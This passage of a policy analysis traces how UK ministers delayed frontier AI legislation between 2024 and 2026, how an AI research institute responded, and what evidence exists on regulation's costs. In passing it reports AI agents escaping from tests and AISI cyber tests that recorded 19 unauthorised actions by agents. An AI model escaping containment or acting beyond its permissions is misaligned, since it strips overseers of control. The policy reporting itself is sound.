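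Witnesses told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. They also described facial recognition used in public places without people's consent, and sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. A prison could still rely on a biased score even if every developer kept its agents contained.

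The two sets of evidence are hard to compare. The agents' escapes matter partly because of what more capable agents might do next. The harms that witnesses described come from systems already in use, though the committee's summary does not give the number of people affected. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, notes that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

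Together they support regulating both developers and users, which most people in this debate accept. The Tony Blair Institute paper acknowledges that many risks depend on who uses a model and for what. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes frontier rules to complement rules on particular uses. The remaining dispute is mainly about which rules should come first. Starting with a narrow bill would deal sooner with agents that escape from tests, but prisoners and workers would have to trust ministers to introduce a second law.

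### Whether regulation costs Britain access and investment

Britain is a small market and imports most of its frontier AI. A developer that disliked British rules could release its models elsewhere first, or not offer them in Britain at all. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that strict and broad rules might deny people in the UK the benefits of AI "without reducing global risks significantly". It also says that doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to protect itself.

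The best evidence on access is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It compares the availability of 375 language model releases in those markets with their availability in the United States. The releases were by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 7% of them in the UK and 11% in the EU. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason, and attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation.

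Data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The UK and EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and the researchers attributed the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applied. This suggests that companies respond to uncertainty and enforcement as well as to the text of a law, so a clearly drafted AI bill might reduce access less than a vague one.

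The delays were less serious than one would think from the headline figures. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK, roughly twice the overall rate. Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that a company had delayed or withheld from either market. Some models went only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two. The researchers thought American national security policy might now be a greater barrier than European regulation.

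The study's attributions are tentative, companies may not disclose their real reasons, and the report was not formally peer reviewed. It covers four American companies and counts minor and major releases equally. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and were not yet enforceable. Britain had no frontier law to study, so the 7% figure does not measure what a narrow bill would do.

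Some commentators have overstated the findings. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, wrote that the rules were "stalling AI adoption", but the researchers counted releases, not how many people or businesses used AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cited the 7% as evidence that regulation "is already delaying" British access. That is true of some models over eight years, but it does not describe the most recent months in the data well. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, drew a more modest lesson, telling Markeviciute that policymakers should treat possible delays as one factor when they design AI rules.

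The evidence on investment is thinner. Benaich and the Center for Data Innovation did not estimate how much Britain would lose, and GovAI did not study the question. Supporters of regulation have not measured its economic benefits either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. This is plausible, but electricity prices or the supply of engineers may matter more to a company deciding where to invest than regulation or public trust.

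## How the bill was delayed and how the Institute responded

Ministers repeatedly delayed the law while politicians, companies and campaigners argued over what it should contain. They postponed the narrow bill, decided to replace it with a broader one, and then left AI legislation out of the next King's Speech. In October 2026 they tried to add some powers over AI developers to a bill on cyber security.

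### From a short bill to a broad one

On 26 July 2024, nine days after the King's Speech, Kyle said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation". That summer he also promised to "shortly launch a consultation" on it. The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney recalled both promises in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) and complained that his department had kept neither.

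Ministers originally planned a short bill that would make frontier developers hand over their models to AISI for testing. There was talk of a draft by the end of 2024, but none appeared, as the Conservative peer Lord Holmes pointed out in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety the month before, so a British law would have held American companies to the kind of duties their own government had just dropped.

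In June 2025, the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety. Writers, musicians and publishers object to AI companies training models on their work without permission, and peers had spent months trying to add protections to the data bill. By including copyright in the AI bill, ministers tied the rules for frontier developers to this dispute, which had little to do with model safety.

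The government's public position did not change. That summer, Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated Kyle's July 2024 promise in the same words. When Olney asked for the date of the consultation in a written question, the department replied with a general statement about working with regulators. No response from the Institute to the February or June reports has been found.

### Five tests and a consultation that never opened

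In August 2025, when ministers finally appeared to be preparing a consultation, the Institute proposed five tests for the bill. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), the tests included who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene. The Institute wanted AI regulated more like aviation and pharmaceuticals.

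Marcus had left much of this open in July 2024. It matters who defines safety because a law could make the voluntary commitments binding and still let each developer set its own limits on risk.

The test about knowing whether a system is safe is harder to meet. The Institute had found in its own research a year earlier that current testing methods could not determine this. Ministers could have set a procedure, such as requiring developers to submit evidence to a regulator before release, as drug companies do, but they would still have had to say what evidence was good enough.

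*UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* (Hersey, 2025) reported the Institute's September estimate that the government could publish a draft bill in April or May 2026 if it opened the consultation in late October. Even on that timetable, the draft would have come almost two years after the King's Speech. Liz Kendall had just replaced Kyle as technology secretary, and Olney urged her to establish AISI in law and give it powers over the most advanced systems.

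The consultation did not open in October. On 29 October, Birtwistle gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights and still spoke of the government's bill as forthcoming. By December the Institute had become more critical. In a release reposted in *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (mr-branding, 2025), it wrote that momentum behind legislation appeared to have stalled, and described the delay and the government's wider move away from regulation as increasingly out of step with public attitudes.

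Marcus made a more practical objection in February 2026, at an event in Parliament where Lord Holmes launched a one-page case for an AI law covering the whole economy. She warned that "wait and see" inevitably becomes "whack-a-mole", meaning ministers who put off a general law end up legislating against one problem after another. Holmes noted that the government had said it needed new primary legislation on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and its proposed AI Growth Lab.

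The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* still suggested that limited legislation on advanced models and copyright might arrive in late 2026. According to a report in March, however, the bill would slip to 2027. The Institute is not known to have replied to that report.

### The King's Speech of 13 May 2026

According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the second King's Speech of the parliament announced 37 bills but mentioned no plans for further regulation of AI. It contained no equivalent of the 2024 speech's "seek to establish" sentence. The law firm DLA Piper concluded that the government had chosen to deal with AI through reforms in particular sectors instead of a dedicated AI law.

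Two of the bills did concern AI. The Regulating for Growth Bill would give a legal basis to "sandboxes", in which businesses test new products while regulators temporarily relax some of the rules. The Police Reform Bill would set out when police may use facial recognition and similar technologies, and create an independent body to oversee them.

Parliament had also just passed the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. It criminalises making or supplying tools for producing fake intimate images, and lets ministers regulate chatbots and other AI services that people use to commit certain serious offences. Creating such images of adults was already a crime. Labour had therefore largely delivered its manifesto ban on sexual deepfakes by May 2026, but had not begun to legislate for frontier developers.

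On the day of the speech the Institute published *Measuring Up*, its report on the government's weak methods for checking AI in public services. According to Think Digital Partners' summary, *Measuring Up* argued that policymakers had focused on writing principles, frameworks and voluntary commitments and paid far less attention to finding out whether they work. Ministers had chosen to leave AI to existing bodies, a policy that depends on those checks. The report was not a reply to the speech, however, and no reply from the Institute is known.

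Three weeks later, in a Lords debate on 4 June, the minister Baroness Lloyd gave the fullest public explanation of the change (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Conservative peer Lord Harper asked her why the government had dropped its commitment to legislate. She answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors, so the government believed that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use".

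Lloyd gave a reason for not passing a single law to cover every sector, which is what Harper had asked about, but she did not explain why the government had dropped the narrower promise it made in 2024. Rules on how banks or hospitals use AI cannot require a developer to test a model before release, and Lloyd's word "most" left room for treating frontier models differently. For frontier models, she pointed to AISI, which had tested more than 30 models and whose findings had led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards.

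Lloyd also said the government had written to 19 regulators in January, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. The Institute had been asking since 2023 for regulators to have a legal duty to apply common principles. Harper, who had served in the Conservative government that declined to create such a duty, said in the same debate that he now supported a short law to create one.

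### The call for a dedicated regulator

The dispute returned to frontier models in July 2026. On 8 July, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told a parliamentary committee that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He also defended the voluntary system, noting that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave AISI access to their main new models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

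The Institute published its own proposal on 13 July. It called AISI's technical capacity world-class, as MLex reported, but objected that AISI relied on companies' cooperation and was not connected to any regulator that could act on its findings. The Institute wanted a dedicated regulator for AI developers with powers to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when harm was identified.

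Better access would not meet this objection. If AISI tests a model before release and finds that it can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, AISI can advise the developer to fix the problem but cannot stop the release. Ritchie made the same point that August in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, replying to people who argued that AISI already provided enough protection.

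The proposal also developed the Institute's earlier position, which had concentrated on strengthening existing regulators. By 2026 the Institute had a specific design for the "first step" that Marcus had described. It had also moved closer to the views of supporters of a frontier law, though many of them would have given the new body less power over releases.

### Ministers under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, and Narayan remained AI minister. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". But AISI's cyber tests in late July had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, and by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, as Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

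Narayan (2026) set out the government's plans to Parliament on 12 October in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. He said the government would make more use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in its computer systems, after two pilots found and addressed 1,352 across 18 departments. Officials were also planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm. A taskforce under Vallance would report to the prime minister on AI more widely.

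Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks, which is in line with the Institute's position. Yet Narayan also said that ministers had spent weeks in talks with the developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI to models before release. The talks succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but ministers would not have had to negotiate access for a body with a legal right to examine models.

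Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026). He had in mind the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, and did not announce an AI bill.

### The clause in the cyber security bill

The bill extends security duties for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. Organisations it covers must notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. Regulators may also designate a company as a critical supplier if a failure on its part could seriously disrupt an essential service, which would bring the supplier under the bill's security and reporting rules.

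Ministers tabled a new clause on AI on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Secondary legislation is the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend.

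Smith, a critic of the clause, described much wider powers, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. The two accounts are compatible, because a government investigating an incident needs some way to make the developer cooperate. But they differ on how much ministers could do before an incident.

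Smith wrote that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier under the clause. The 2024 pledge had selected companies by how powerful their models were, whereas the clause would apply to models that essential services depend on. A less powerful model that helped to run a power station might therefore be covered, while the retailer's hiring tool would not be, even if it treated applicants badly.

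Smith's complaint about scrutiny was stronger. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records that MPs completed their stages on 16 June and that a Lords committee examined the bill on 1 and 3 September. The clause appeared more than six weeks later, just before the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes. Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine it. If there had been a separate AI bill, both Houses would have debated its principle and examined its powers over developers line by line.

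It is unclear whether the clause had become law by early December. If enacted, it could provide a power to compel testing, which was part of what the Institute requested in July. It would not create the dedicated regulator, and neither account of the clause includes a general power to set conditions for releasing a model publicly.

### International principles first

On 30 November Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out the plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself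 without human direction, and said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. Britain could require disclosure and independent checks at home without waiting for the G20, though an international agreement might reach developers abroad more effectively than a British law. Burnham's approach also sets no date for a bill. The Institute's view of the speech is not known.

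### Whether asking for more cost the Institute time

Marcus wanted a bill soon and comprehensive legislation eventually. In June 2025 ministers said the bill would come later because it would be broader, so the Institute's demand for broad legislation appeared to have worked against its demand for a quick bill.

Neither her original request nor the Tony Blair Institute's proposal had this problem, because neither required ministers to hold back a short frontier bill while they worked on a longer one.

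However, the Institute became more demanding about the first step. In its five tests, it asked ministers to settle difficult questions about safety and enforcement before legislating, and Birtwistle criticised the expected bill for neglecting systems already in use. A minister who wanted to take more time could have cited these points as reasons.

Still, the broad bill of June 2025 differed from the one the Institute had asked for, as it reportedly added copyright, which Marcus's statement did not mention. Copyright was also a poor subject to add to an urgent bill. In spring 2026, the government told a Lords committee that it "no longer has a preferred option" on the issue, according to Osborne Clarke.

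The bill's breadth explains only part of the delay. In February 2025, ministers were reported to be delaying it to align with Washington. In June 2026 Lloyd argued for regulating AI where people use it, and by December Burnham wanted international principles first. Because the reasons changed while the bill remained delayed, a lack of political will to regulate frontier developers probably explains more of the delay than the difficulty of drafting a broad law. The Institute might have done better to press for the short bill alone in 2025, but by then ministers had already postponed it once for other reasons.

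### The requests of July 2024 in December 2026

Parliament and the government have acted on some of Marcus's requests separately. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, for example, revised the rules on automated decisions, though Birtwistle criticised how it did so. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* listed the ICO's plans for new guidance on such decisions and a statutory code of practice on AI, with a focus on recruitment and public services. These could help the rejected job applicant if the ICO has the money to enforce them.

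| Request in July 2024 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A bill on frontier developers early in the parliament | No bill introduced; ministers proposed some powers through the cyber security bill in October 2026 |
| Binding rules in place of voluntary commitments | Developers still give AISI access by agreement |
| Statutory footing for AISI | No dedicated Act; AISI cannot compel testing or block a release |
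| More powers and resources for regulators | Ministers asked 19 regulators for plans and funded some pilots, but created no general duty to apply AI principles |
| Rules on police facial recognition | The Police Reform Bill, announced in May 2026, would set conditions for its use and create an oversight body |
| Rules on AI in the public sector | No dedicated law; general rules on automated decisions apply |
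| Rules on AI in the workplace | No dedicated law; the ICO planned guidance covering recruitment |
| Transparency and redress | The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions; no AI ombudsman |
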